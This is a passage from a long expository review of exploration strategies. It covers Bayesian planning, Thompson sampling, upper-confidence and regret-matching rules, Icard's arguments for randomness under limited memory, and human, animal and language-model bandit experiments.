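Like Thompson sampling, the agent also failed to choose actions for the information they provide. In one test, exactly one of ten arms gave a payoff of 1, and an eleventh arm gave a smaller payoff that revealed which one it was. The agent didn't learn to pull the eleventh arm first. Arumugam and Griffiths built another agent that found the best strategy by following a separate rule that includes information gain directly. It minimises the ratio of its squared expected loss to the information it expects to gain.

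The written posterior became unreliable as problems grew. In RiverSwim, an agent can collect a small reward downstream or swim against the current for a much larger one. On a river with three positions, the agent did about as well as ordinary posterior sampling when it used OpenAI's o1-mini, but not when it used GPT-4o. With four positions, it failed with o1-mini too. The language model kept assigning some probability to moves that never happened, and it often made poor choices even when the written guess was accurate. Both language models date from 2024, and stronger ones may cope with longer rivers.

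### Whether approximation answers the objection

The theorems about exact planning don't directly apply to these methods, since none of them plans exactly. But Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation doesn't remove the objection that Bayesian exploration takes too much computation. Approximating a Bayesian calculation is often as hard as doing it exactly, unless something restricts the inputs. Anyone who proposes that a mind approximates the ideal therefore still has to explain what makes the approximation feasible.

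Thompson sampling requires only one draw from the posterior, but even that can be intractable. In the earlier network of yes-or-no facts, the final fact is true exactly when the others satisfy a logical formula. Once the agent learns that the final fact is true, only solutions to the formula have any probability left, so a single draw from the posterior would solve an NP-hard problem. A sampler that produced a solution only half the time would be nearly as powerful, because one can quickly check each draw and try again.

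Even when drawing models is easy, the number of simulations tree search needs can double with every extra step, as in the example with twenty choices. Lusena and colleagues proved that even a fairly good policy can be hard to find, so a better search method can't always avoid this growth.

Moving the work into training helps an agent that will face many similar problems, since it only has to train once. But complexity theorists consider it very unlikely that networks of moderate size could solve every problem in a PSPACE-hard family, even with unlimited time to prepare them. Such networks make decisions quickly, so they would provide fast solutions to problems that are believed to have none.

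Defenders of approximation can reply that these are worst cases and that real problems are more restricted. Choosing a restaurant rarely requires satisfying an arbitrary logical formula, and one restaurant's quality is usually weak evidence about another's. Training also optimizes a network's average performance, so the network can do well despite failing on rare, hard problems.

This is a reasonable reply, but anyone who makes it concedes the main point of Kwisthout and colleagues. Much of the tractability now comes from restricting the problems, and under strong enough restrictions the agent may not need to approximate. With independent arms, for example, it can calculate the Gittins index. Approximation itself helps in cases like that of the dinner guest with a guaranteed payoff, where a good choice is easy to find but the best one isn't.

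To support the reply, someone would need to state the restriction in advance and check that real problems satisfy it. The restriction might be that only a few facts depend on one another, or that useful information is never more than a few steps away. A good test would keep the restriction in place while making the problems steadily larger, and measure how many simulations or how much training the agent needs to stay within a fixed margin of the optimum. Success on problems of one size isn't enough, as RiverSwim illustrates.

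Researchers could start by repeating Mikulik and colleagues' experiment with three arms, then four and five, including arms whose payoffs depend on a shared hidden cause, for as long as they can still compute exact solutions. Approximation would look like a real answer to the objection for problems of this kind if the training needed grew roughly with the square of the number of arms, but not if it doubled with every new arm.

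## The case for simple adaptive rules

An adaptive rule adjusts an agent's behaviour to its past payoffs without using a prior, often with a formula short enough to work out by hand. Defenders of these rules argue that they have guarantees that don't depend on a prior, and that some keep working when the agent's model of the world is wrong, so they shouldn't be seen as crude copies of the Bayesian calculation.

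### Two rules and one choice

An agent using the ε-greedy rule picks the arm with the highest average payoff so far, except that with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. An agent using an upper-confidence rule gives each arm a score, which is its average payoff plus a margin for error, and picks the arm with the highest score. In a version that Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002 for payoffs between 0 and 1, the score is

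average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm.

Suppose arm A has succeeded 630 times in 900 pulls and arm B 50 times in 100. With ε = 0.1, the ε-greedy agent picks A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05. The upper-confidence agent picks B, because it scores A at 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82 and B at 0.50 + 0.37 = 0.87. If B keeps succeeding half the time, the agent will pull it about 33 times before going back to A.

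A Bayesian who started with flat priors would consider those pulls wasted, because it would put the chance that B is better below 1 in 10,000. But ln t grows without limit, so a neglected arm will eventually have the highest score again. The upper-confidence agent therefore never abandons an arm for good, while the impatient Bayes-optimal agent described earlier can do so after a single failure.

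### What a regret guarantee promises

If the true rates are 0.7 and 0.5, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the expected regret. The totals for expected regret over a million pulls are as follows.

| Rule | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| Picking an arm at random every time | 100,000 |
| ε-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1 | About 10,000 |
| Upper-confidence rule | At most 554 |
| Approximate lower limit for any rule that does well at all rates | 32 |

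The ε-greedy agent does badly because it never reduces its exploration. Decreasing ε in proportion to 1/t can fix this, but choosing a safe rate of decrease requires knowing something about the gap between the arms.

The last row comes from a 1985 theorem by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins. The theorem covers rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of pulls T, whatever the arms' rates are. This excludes rules like "always pull A", which has no regret if A is better but large regret if it isn't.

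An agent that sees B succeed half the time has to consider that it might have been unlucky and that B's true rate might be slightly above 0.7. The probability of such bad luck over n pulls shrinks roughly like e^(−0.087n), where 0.087 is ½ ln(0.5/0.7) + ½ ln(0.5/0.3). If the agent wrongly gives up on B, its loss grows in proportion to T, so it must keep the probability of this mistake down to about 1/T. That takes about ln T / 0.087 pulls of B, or 158 when T is a million, each with an expected loss of 0.2. Lai and Robbins also found rules that reach this limit in the long run.

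None of these calculations uses a prior. The limit of 554 applies to any two arms whose rates differ by 0.2, however surprising those rates might be to the agent. The Bayes-optimal policy is instead guaranteed to do at least as well as any other policy on average over the agent's prior. If the prior made the true rates very unlikely, that average may be a poor guide to how the agent will do.

### The Bayesian reply

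A Bayesian can answer that the guarantee covers every environment in a certain class, and choosing the class is itself an assumption about the world. The upper-confidence guarantee, for example, requires each arm to have a fixed rate. After a million pulls in the example above, the agent tries the worse arm only about once every 20,000 pulls. If that arm then improved, the agent could take a very long time to notice.

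Other rules have guarantees however the payoffs change, provided the changes don't depend on the agent's choices. These guarantees usually compare the agent with the best single arm, so their value depends on the assumption that sticking with one arm is a good standard. Suppose two restaurants alternate, so that each evening one is excellent and the other is terrible. Always going to the same one gets the agent a good meal half the time. An agent with zero regret by this standard might do no better, while one that noticed the pattern would eat well every night.

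A rule that assumes less also can't use knowledge that the agent has. Suppose the agent knows that one arm has a rate of 0.7 and the other 0.5, but not which is which. Every pull of either arm is evidence about both. A Bayesian who always picks the arm more likely to be better has an expected regret that stays below a fixed limit, however long the problem lasts. The upper-confidence agent doesn't use what it knows about the rates, and its regret keeps growing.

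The reply shows that every rule makes assumptions, but simple rules assume less. They assume that the rates are fixed, while the Bayesian approach also assumes how likely each possible rate is. An agent should use reliable information about the rates if it has any, but if it would have to make up the probabilities, it has a good reason to prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on them.

### Where the two approaches meet

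For patient agents, the two approaches can give nearly the same answer. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, studies arms whose payoffs follow a normal distribution around an unknown average. If the agent's belief about that average is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the Gittins index is

μ + Φ⁻¹(γ)σ + an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1

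A normally distributed quantity has probability γ of being below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(γ) standard deviations. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, Φ⁻¹(γ) is about 2.33. An arm with an estimated average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 would have an index of about 14.65, ignoring the error. This index is a confidence bound, since the agent is 99% sure that the arm's true average is lower.

Russo's proof, like Weber's, treats the index as the highest charge per pull that a gambler would accept. Russo gets an upper limit by imagining that a single pull reveals the arm's true average, which can only help the gambler. He gets a lower limit by considering a gambler who explores for a fixed number of pulls and then either quits or stays forever. As the gambler becomes more patient, exploring takes up a smaller share of the future, and the two limits converge.

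Fu Chang and Lai had already found a link of this kind in 1987, but with a much more complicated analysis. Russo concludes that one can view Lai and Robbins's confidence bounds roughly as a generalisation of the Gittins index and an approximation to it. So, at least for simple bandits, the margin for error is close to what a patient Bayesian would calculate.

The match can be poor for less patient agents. An untried arm with a flat prior has a 90% chance of having a rate below 0.9, but its Gittins index at γ = 0.9 is only 0.703. (The theorem doesn't cover success-or-failure arms, and extending it to other distributions was left as an open problem.) The index also accounts for payoff noise, which affects how quickly the agent can learn. Confidence-bound rules don't, so they can explore wastefully when noise is high and time is short.

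### Adapting to other players

A player in a game can adapt without predicting the other players. In regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, each player looks back at the rounds in which they chose their most recent action. For each alternative, they calculate how much more they would have earned by choosing it in all those rounds, and divide the gain by the total number of rounds played. They switch to an alternative with probability proportional to this average gain. If no alternative would have done better, they repeat their last action.

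Suppose that in ten rounds of matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, the player who wants to match has played heads six times, including the last round. The opponent showed heads in two of those six rounds and tails in four. The player lost 2 overall in those six rounds and would have won 2 by playing tails instead. That is a difference of 4, or 0.4 per round over all ten rounds. The player divides this average by a constant large enough to keep the switching probabilities below 1. If the constant is 4, the player switches to tails with probability 0.1.

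Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone uses this procedure, the long-run frequencies of the players' combined actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as if a mediator had privately told each of them what to do and nobody could gain by disobeying. Traffic lights work like this, because a driver who sees red does best to stop as long as the drivers with a green light go. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so approaching this set is a weaker requirement than approaching a Nash equilibrium. Only the frequencies approach the set, so the players' behaviour needn't settle down.

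Regret matchers need to know only their own payoffs and everyone's past moves. They don't form beliefs about the next move or choose best responses, so Foster and Young's theorem that rational players often can't both learn to predict each other isn't an obstacle for them.

Regret matching is weak against opponents who react, because players calculate what they would have earned if the others had still made the same moves. This assumption is reasonable for a slot machine, but another player may retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two players who have always cooperated get 3 per round. Each calculates that defecting would have earned 5, and both start defecting. The only correlated equilibrium of the single-round game is for both to defect, so they end up averaging about 1. A player who considered the other's reaction might have kept cooperating.

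Foster and Young proposed a procedure in 2003 that does use predictions, in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Each player holds one hypothesis at a time about the other's strategy for the repeated game:

1. The player chooses an almost optimal response to the current hypothesis, with a little randomness so that every action remains possible.
2. From time to time, the player compares the other's recent actions with what the hypothesis predicts.
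3. If the difference is too large, the player drops the hypothesis and picks a new one at random. Otherwise, the player keeps it.

If the players set the tests and the amount of randomness suitably, their strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game nearly all the time. Wrong hypotheses soon fail a test, and the players keep searching. When both hypotheses happen to be nearly right, they pass almost every test and can last a long time. A player will sometimes reject a good hypothesis by chance, which restarts the search, so play can leave equilibrium and return later.

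These players do learn to predict each other most of the time. They avoid the impossibility theorem because they aren't perfectly rational. They also respond to failure differently from Bayesians, who can only move weight among the models in their prior. When a hypothesis fails, these players discard it and draw another from a range wide enough to include something close to any strategy with a limited memory. This search is slow, because both players have to find a good enough hypothesis at the same time by chance. If one hypothesis in a thousand is good enough for each player, they might need about a million attempts.

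### A wrong model that earns nearly as much as the right one

Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, study a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller assumes that demand is a straight line, α − βp, although the true curve may be quite different. The seller works in stages:

1. Charge the price that currently looks best for a number of periods, then a slightly different price for the same number.
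2. Fit a straight line to the sales at those two prices.
3. Move to α/(2β), the price that would bring in the most revenue if the line were correct, and start the next stage.

The stages get longer and the difference between the two prices shrinks. Suppose a customer's true probability of buying at price p is e^(−p/2), which makes the best price 2. If we ignore random variation in sales and make the two prices very close, the fitted line is tangent to the curve at the current price, and the seller's next price is p/2 + 1. Starting from 4, the seller charges 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and the distance from the best price halves at every stage.

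The line describes demand poorly at most prices, but near the current price its height and slope are about right. That is enough for the seller to work out whether raising or lowering the price would increase revenue. The price can settle only where neither change would increase revenue, which is at the true best price.

Besbes and Zeevi prove that the seller's regret after T periods is at most a constant times (log T)²√T. Even when demand is linear and the seller knows it, no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. So in the long run, using the wrong model adds little to the growth of regret. The guarantee is weaker over shorter horizons. If the constant were 1, the bound would allow an average loss of 0.19 per period over a million periods, when the best price in the example earns 0.74. Besbes and Zeevi suspect that the (log T)² factor comes from their method of proof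 and not from a real loss.

Their simulations are better evidence of what happens sooner. They drew 500 random demand curves of each type and measured what share of the best possible revenue the seller earned over 1,000 periods. This table shows some of the results.

| Noise in demand | Price variation | Linear demand | Exponential demand | S-shaped (logit) demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Medium | 95% | 96% | 95% |
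| Higher | Small | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| Higher | Large | 87% | 97% | 96% |

With noisy demand, small price variations gave the seller too little information, and the wrong model then did worse than the right one. Larger variations fixed this, though they lost revenue when demand was linear. Deliberate variation also prevents the problem described earlier, where a seller keeps charging a price that reveals nothing about demand. But it is a separate rule for exploring, which the Bayesian account was supposed to make unnecessary.

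Besbes and Zeevi point out several ways for the method to fail:

- **The model is too rigid.** Suppose the seller fixes α at 1, which is the true demand at a price of zero in the example, and estimates only β. The price then settles at 1.39 instead of 2, and the seller loses about 6% of the possible revenue forever. With other demand curves, the price can swing back and forth endlessly, and the seller may wrongly conclude that customers keep changing.
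- **The test prices never move.** A seller who always tests prices of 1 and 4 fits a line to the wrong part of the curve and settles on 2.43.
- **Old data hold the estimate back.** In one set of simulations, the seller started at 4.5 and used all past sales to fit the line. After 10,000 periods, the most common price was 2.75. A seller who used only the latest stage ended up near 2.
- **The curve bends too sharply.** The proof needs each stage to shrink the error. With S-shaped demand, this isn't assured at prices where more than three-quarters of customers would buy.

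The theorem also assumes that demand doesn't change over time and that there is a single best price. If revenue peaks at two different prices, a seller could settle on the one that earns less, since small price changes would never reveal the other. In general, a simple wrong model should do well when the agent can keep refitting it to data from near its current choice and local improvements lead to the best option. It should do badly when the best option is far away and the options in between look worse.

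### Does exploration need randomness?

The upper-confidence rule, the Gittins index and the seller's pricing method all explore deterministically, so exploration doesn't require randomness. But many adaptive rules use randomness, and people disagree about whether it can ever be more than a convenience.

Bayesians argue that choosing at random can't have a higher expected utility than choosing the best option. Suppose an agent thinks action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 6. Choosing A with probability r and B otherwise is worth 10r + 6(1 − r), which is never more than 10. The expected utility of any random choice is an average of the options' utilities, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. The same applies to whole policies, so some deterministic policy is always at least as good as a random one.

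Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, defended a strong version of this view in 2008. He argued that whenever randomness seems to improve an algorithm, we should suspect that the comparison hides something odd. One method he discussed, where randomness does seem to help, combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts. Each expert starts with the same weight, which is halved after every mistake that expert makes. If there are 16 experts and the best makes ten mistakes, an agent that always follows the side with more weight makes at most 34 mistakes. An agent that picks each side with a probability equal to its share of the weight makes at most about 19 on average.

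Yudkowsky replied that these are worst cases, and that the worst case for the deterministic agent is an environment whose outcomes are chosen with advance knowledge of its every prediction. The proof for the random agent assumes that outcomes can't depend on the coin flip, and without that assumption the advantage disappears. In an ordinary environment, where the heavier side is right 70% of the time, an agent that always follows it is wrong 30% of the time, while one that follows it only 70% of the time is wrong 42% of the time.

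The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never helps on average when the probabilities of the possible inputs are known. But he argued that programmers often don't know them and want a method that works for every input. Suppose a row of a million boxes contains 250,000 prizes, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. Any fixed order of opening the boxes could require 250,001 tries if the prizes are in unlucky places. Someone who opens boxes at random needs about four tries on average, wherever the prizes are.

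In a 2014 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt sided with Aaronson and said the dispute was really about Bayesianism. He pointed out that randomness is useful even against opponents who aren't superintelligent. Anyone who keeps losing at rock–paper–scissors can break even on average by choosing at random. Software also has to work in settings its designer can't foresee, so a component reliable only for a particular distribution of inputs is hard to reuse.

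Steinhardt also argued that a universal prior doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a fast deterministic program gives wrong answers on some inputs, and a short program exists that always gives the right ones. Another short program could search for an input on which the two differ. A universal prior gives that input substantial weight because a short program can produce it. So a program that almost never fails under such a prior has to work on every input.

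The two sides agree on the mathematics. Yudkowsky is right that randomness adds nothing for an agent that has a prior and can carry out the best policy. But as Aaronson and Steinhardt point out, it can improve a guarantee that has to hold for every environment, including one that happens to exploit a fixed pattern in the agent's choices.

### Randomness as a substitute for memory

*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) describes a use for randomness that even a convinced Bayesian should accept. Icard first allows that an agent may have to act before it has worked out a good prior, and that the best option it knows may be a random one. A footballer taking a penalty has no time to model the goalkeeper, but choosing a side at random guarantees an even chance of going the opposite way from him. Randomness would then be a shortcut for agents that can't think for longer, but Icard's second argument applies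 even if thinking takes no effort, as long as memory is limited.

In one example, a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with equal prior probability, and the agent has to keep guessing which. Its memory has only two states, one for each guess. The best deterministic agent guesses 99% until it sees a tail, and then guesses 90% forever. After 100 tosses it is right 68% of the time, but even a 99% coin eventually lands tails, so after 500 tosses it does barely better than chance. A better agent also switches to 90% when it sees a tail, but after each later head it returns to 99% with probability of about 0.03. After the first few dozen tosses, it is right about 77% of the time, however long the sequence is.

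The argument from averages fails here because the random agent tosses a new coin at each step, which produces behaviour that no deterministic agent with two states can produce. If it instead chose one of those agents at random at the start, it would end up near chance on average, because every one of them does.

In another of Icard's examples, a driver will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. Each sign has a 10% chance of hiding a police officer, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K because the wear on the car builds up. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, at an expected total of 27.1, but the driver has to keep count. A driver with no memory has two deterministic options, always stopping, which costs 28.1, and never stopping, which costs 70 on average. Tossing a coin once to choose between them is worse than always stopping. But skipping each sign with probability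 0.1 costs 27.4 on average, because the driver skips about the right number without counting.

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that L = BPL, which might seem to undermine these results. L is the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the same except that the computer may toss coins and has a small chance of error. The theorem means that coin tosses don't let a computer solve any more problems with so little memory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, ranks it among the results that could each have been the year's best in theoretical computer science. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Complexity and Lean*, report that OpenAI has also released a version for the proof checker Lean.

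The theorem doesn't affect Icard's argument. He had already written that most researchers expected this kind of result, and he based his case for randomising on something else. A computer that replaces its coin tosses with a deterministic method may need several times as much memory. The definition of L allows this, but an agent limited to two states can't add memory.

The computer can also reread its input any number of times, while Icard's agents see each observation once. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to know how many different people visited during the year. With a complete guest book, the owner can check whether each name appeared earlier, remembering only two places in the book and a running total. Without the book, the owner would have to remember a huge number of faces. Icard reports that no deterministic method using much less memory than this can even approximate the count for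 every possible stream of customers, but a randomized method can.

The same limit on memory can give an explorer a reason to choose at random. Suppose the newcomer wants to try somewhere new on a tenth of evenings. Doing so every tenth evening means remembering how many evenings have passed since the last attempt, and the upper-confidence rule requires a full record of visits to each restaurant. A newcomer who can remember only the name of a favourite can instead roll a ten-sided die each evening and try somewhere new whenever it lands on one.

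## How people and animals explore

A newcomer who picks restaurants by rolling a die may visit the same ones, in the same order, as a newcomer who calculates the Bayes-optimal policy. To find out how people and animals explore, researchers therefore need situations where random and Bayes-optimal exploration would lead to different choices. They also need to know whether any behaviour could count against the Bayesian account, since every policy is optimal under some prior.

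### A test that some explorers fail

In *Exploration and Correlation*, Piermont and Teper (2019) ask what an observer can learn about someone who chooses one option at a time. Even if the observer knew how this person ranks every possible strategy, they could recover only the person's beliefs about each option separately, after each possible history. But those beliefs must be consistent with each other in a certain way if they come from updating a prior over fixed success rates.

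Suppose a good meal is worth 1 and a bad one 0. On the newcomer's last evening, information has no further use, so we can offer a guaranteed payoff instead of a meal at restaurant A and find the amount that makes the newcomer indifferent. That amount is the newcomer's probability of a good meal at A. Repeating this with different histories might give these results:

- The newcomer gives A a probability of 0.5 before any meals, and gives B 0.7 after a good meal at A.
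- The newcomer gives B a probability of 0.5 before any meals, and gives A 0.6 after a good meal at B.

A good meal at A followed by one at B then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, while the same two meals in the opposite order have a probability of 0.30. If the restaurants' success rates are fixed, the order of the visits can't matter, so no prior over fixed rates can produce both numbers. Piermont and Teper also prove the converse, that if reordering the visits along with their results never changes the probability, for any number of visits, then some prior over fixed rates accounts for all the beliefs.

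Piermont and Teper treat this condition as a test of whether someone is Bayesian, but it applies only to a Bayesian who thinks the rates are fixed. Someone who gives extra weight to recent meals will fail the test, because a good meal followed by a bad one leaves them with a lower opinion of the restaurant than a bad meal followed by a good one. Yet a Bayesian who thinks the restaurant might hire a new chef should also give recent meals more weight.

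Some beliefs never affect choices. Piermont and Teper (2016), in *Plans of Action*, give the example of two investments that each succeed half the time. The investments might succeed together whenever the economy does well, or independently. An investor who already knows each one's odds and can choose only one per period has no reason to act differently in the two cases.

The full test would require measuring a person's indifference point after many different histories. Bandit experiments usually record only one choice at each step, so researchers instead compare how well different models predict those choices.

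### Great tits at two feeders

In 1978, John Krebs, Alejandro Kacelnik and Peter Taylor published an early comparison of animal behavior with the optimal policy. They gave great tits two feeding places that gave food at random, one more often than the other. The birds tried both for a while and then fed almost entirely at the better one. They settled on it sooner when the difference in how often the two places gave food was larger, roughly as the optimal policy predicted.

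A much simpler rule also predicts this. Suppose a bird alternates between the feeders until one is three rewards ahead, then stays with that one. The bird needs about 20 tries on average to settle if the feeders give a reward on 40% and 10% of tries, and about 40 if they do so on 30% and 20%. It only has to remember which feeder is ahead and by how much.

Varying how long the food will be available would distinguish between the two explanations. The optimal policy samples for longer when there is more time to benefit from finding the better feeder, but the simple rule always stops sampling once one feeder leads by three.

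### One experiment, two winners

Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, had 451 people play 20 games each. Every game had four options and 15 choices, and each option had a fixed success rate. The researchers compared four models:

- **Guessing:** choose at random every time.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift:** repeat a choice after a success, and switch to a random other option after a failure.
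- **Success ratio:** choose the option with the highest success rate so far, estimated with Laplace's formula.
- **Optimal:** follow the Bayes-optimal policy for 15 choices, using a prior fitted to the individual player.

All the models except guessing allowed for occasional mistakes. Win-stay, lose-shift was the best model for about half the players. The optimal policy was best for only around a quarter, even with a prior chosen to suit each player, and the success ratio was best for about as many. Guessing was the best model for very few.

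The optimal model can produce very different choices depending on its prior. Steyvers and colleagues describe a game with four options and two choices left. The first option is untried, the second has succeeded once in two tries, the third twice in five, and the fourth has failed on its only try. An optimistic prior favours the first option, a very pessimistic one favours the third, and priors in between favour the second, so only the fourth is never optimal.

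Steyvers and colleagues limited this freedom by assuming that each player had the same prior in all 20 games. They also averaged each model's fit over its possible settings, which penalises a model that does well only with a carefully chosen prior. This makes the result for the optimal players more convincing. But the inferred priors varied widely even though everyone played games with the same success rates. A better check would be to ask people beforehand what success rates they expect and see whether the optimists explore more.

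Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, analysed the same games and found a different winner. Their best model combines Bayesian learning with planning one step ahead. It gives each option the score

expected payoff + choices left afterwards × expected rise in the best estimate from one more try

In the earlier problem with two pulls and a safe arm at 0.55, the unknown arm scores 0.5 + 1 × 0.058 = 0.558, so this model favors exploring, as the optimal policy does. In the model, players also act as if an option's success rate may change at any time. The model fit their choices best with about one change every five choices, although the experimenters had told them that the rates were fixed.

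This model predicted choices in games left out of the fitting significantly better than any of its rivals, though its advantage over the same planner with fixed rates only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). When Zhang and Yu fitted the models to each player separately, an ε-greedy rule that also allowed for changing rates did nearly as well overall, predicting early choices better than the one-step planner but later ones worse. The optimal policy was also at a disadvantage because, to save computation, Zhang and Yu used the rate of change fitted for the one-step planner instead of fitting a separate one.

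The players may still have been approximating the Bayesian ideal. When Zhang and Yu simulated a player who followed the optimal policy, the one-step planner made the same choice more than 90% of the time. Even win-stay, lose-shift matched well over 60% of the choices, because the optimal player also nearly always stays after a success. A model that makes most of the same choices as the optimal policy can therefore still fit people better.

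A different experiment could distinguish the one-step planner from the optimal policy. Suppose a safe arm always gives 0.7, and the player has a flat prior over the other arm's success rate. One success would raise the estimate to only 2/3, so a single try could never change the player's preference. The one-step planner therefore never tries the unknown arm, no matter how many choices are left. But with 20 choices left, the player can try it, quit if either of the first two tries fails, and otherwise stay. That plan has an expected total reward of 14.08, compared with 14 for always choosing the safe arm. The optimal policy must do at least as well, so it also explores.

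### The number of choices left

In an ordinary bandit game, people more often choose the options they like, so they know more about them. This makes it hard to tell whether they are avoiding an option because it is unfamiliar or because it seems bad. The horizon task solves this by telling players which of two slot machines to play in each of the first four rounds. Depending on the game, they see either one payoff from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. They then choose freely, either once or several times.

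Learning about the less familiar machine is useless with one choice left but can improve later choices with six left. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) reports that people sought more information when they had six choices, as the Bayesian account predicts. This counts against an ε-greedy rule with a fixed ε and against win-stay, lose-shift, since neither depends on the number of remaining choices.

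People also chose more randomly when they had six choices left. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* explains how to measure this. When players have seen two payoffs from each machine, they have the same amount of information about both, so they can't learn more by choosing the one with the lower average. If they choose it more often in longer games, that is random exploration. A Bayes-optimal player wouldn't do this, but *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* points out that the right amount of random exploration can come close to optimal performance. People who can't work out the optimal policy may therefore have a good reason to choose more randomly when they have more time left.

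These two kinds of exploration seem to have partly separate causes. Magnetic stimulation of the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, affected information seeking but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that people who discount future rewards more steeply also seek less information. This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which impatience reduces the value of learning. The finding is better evidence than a prior that fits the data well, because the researchers measured discounting separately with a questionnaire.

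Rats also sought information in a version of the horizon task adapted for them, but the number of choices left had the opposite effect to the one it has in people. This doesn't fit the optimal policy, unless the rats misunderstood how many choices they had.

### Two ways of using uncertainty

In 2018, Samuel Gershman introduced another design, in which people are told whether each option is safe or risky. A safe option gives the same payoff every time, while a risky one gives payoffs that vary around an unknown average. This design helps researchers distinguish between two rules that both depend on uncertainty.

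An agent that adds a bonus for uncertainty prefers a risky option to a safe one with the same expected payoff, while Thompson sampling would choose each half the time. Thompson sampling becomes more random as both options become more uncertain. Suppose one option's estimated average is 2 points higher than the other's, and the agent's beliefs about both are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Thompson sampling then picks the better one 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 4, this falls to 64%. An agent with an uncertainty bonus would add the same amount to both options, so its preference wouldn't change.

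*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* used this design with 31 people in a brain scanner. Their choices depended on uncertainty in both ways. Each rule requires a measure of the agent's uncertainty, which an average payoff alone can't provide. This is decent evidence that people track something like a posterior, but it doesn't show that they use it to plan many steps ahead.

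### Changing payoffs and related options

If payoffs can change, old evidence becomes less reliable, so a Bayesian should keep exploring. Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards tested this with a task in which people could either observe an outcome without earning anything or bet on it without seeing the result. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation in an Information-Selective Symmetric Reversal Bandit Task* reports that people observed more often when they believed the payoffs were changing, even if this was false. The experimenters influenced this belief directly, so they didn't have to infer it from the choices it was supposed to explain.

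People also differ in how they track real changes. Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009), in *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, studied bandits whose payoffs changed either suddenly or gradually. They compared two particle filters, which approximate a posterior by keeping a limited number of sampled possibilities. One could come close to the optimal solution for sudden changes. The other, which was simpler and more psychologically plausible, accounted for most of the differences between people.

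People's tendency to repeat their last choice doesn't fit either kind of approximation. In a bandit with four options whose payoffs drifted over time, *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* found that the best model combined Bayesian learning with a bonus for uncertainty and another for repeating the last choice. A Bayes-optimal player would have no reason to favour the last choice unless switching itself lowered utility. The utility function could include a penalty for switching, but this would explain little without separate evidence that people find switching unpleasant.

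Related options provide a further test. Suppose two restaurants share a supplier, and the newcomer thinks their success rates are equally likely to be both 1/4 or both 3/4. After a good meal at A, the expected rate at B rises from 1/2 to 5/8. If the choice on the last evening is between B and a guaranteed payoff of 0.6, a Bayesian goes to B, while someone who learns about each restaurant separately takes the guaranteed payoff. An experiment has to relate the underlying rates, because Piermont and Teper showed that a link between the two restaurants' results on the same evening doesn't affect anyone's best choice.

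The model in *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* uses Bayesian learning to generalise from one option to similar ones. It then gives uncertain options a bonus and adds some randomness to its choices, but it doesn't plan ahead. If a model like this predicts choices well, that is stronger evidence for Bayesian learning than for Bayes-optimal exploration.

### Recent comparisons

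In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (February 2026), Guiomar, Torre and colleagues used a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the others 50% of the time. Players can press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything, though up to three buttons may be unavailable in any round. They then say which button is different. In total, 46 people played 4,600 games.

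An optimal player would be right 67.8% of the time, while people were right about 61% of the time. Guiomar and colleagues worked out how much of this difference came from each stage:

| Players | Lost through choice of buttons | Lost through the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Language models using extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

People therefore gathered evidence almost as well as possible but used it less well, while the language models were better at using evidence than at gathering it. The best language model, GPT-5 mini, succeeded about as often as people did.

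This seems to strongly support the Bayesian account of human exploration, but the optimal strategy in this task is simply to press whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the odd one out. Someone could do this without considering the value of information. Pressing buttons also loses no reward, so the experiment doesn't test how people weigh learning against reward.

Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model that starts from the Bayesian posterior and adds imperfect memory, habits and biases. It predicted choices better than a baseline that used only how often each player chose each button. The improvement held for all 38 players and groups they fitted, and averaged 6.29 units of log-likelihood per game. This shows that choices depended on the evidence, but not whether a simpler rule for exploring would have predicted them just as well.

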